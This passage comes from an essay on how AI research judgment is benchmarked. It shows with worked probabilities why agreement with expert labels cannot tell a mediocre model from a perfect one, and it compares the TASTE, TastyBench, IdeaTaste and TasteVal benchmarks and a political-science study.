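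Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of who is right. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability a, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two of them then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 77% when a is about 87%. A model that picks the better proposal with probability m, also making independent mistakes, would match the labels with probability

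a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m).

For this to be 60%, m must be about 64%, so the model would be a much worse judge than the experts.

But suppose instead that the experts share a mistaken research fashion, which makes each of them choose the worse proposal 87% of the time on 36% of the pairs. They would still agree with one another 77% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would match their labels on

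0.64 × 87% + 0.36 × 13% ≈ 60%

of the pairs. The same two figures, 60% and 77%, therefore fit both a mediocre model and a perfect one. The positional bias makes perfection very unlikely for the models in this study, but finding that bias took a separate test of whether their choices were consistent.

The experts' labels may not reflect their own considered views. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered view. Selecting the pairs on which experts felt confident and agreed removes misreadings and careless scores, but it can't remove a belief that most of the field shares and might make such beliefs more common in the data.

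### Comparing research choices with results

Other benchmarks compare models' choices with what happened later. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers gather citations. Models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in 2026. The proposals matched these publications much less closely than human work did. Both measures depend on what researchers chose to cite or pursue, so a model that correctly spotted a neglected problem would lose points until other researchers took it up.

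Experiments can provide a more independent check. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The benchmark measures how much compute a model's experiments need to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

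TASTE and TasteVal give very different impressions of models' research judgment. They use different standards and also test different skills, since in TasteVal the problem and the way to score progress on it are already chosen. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
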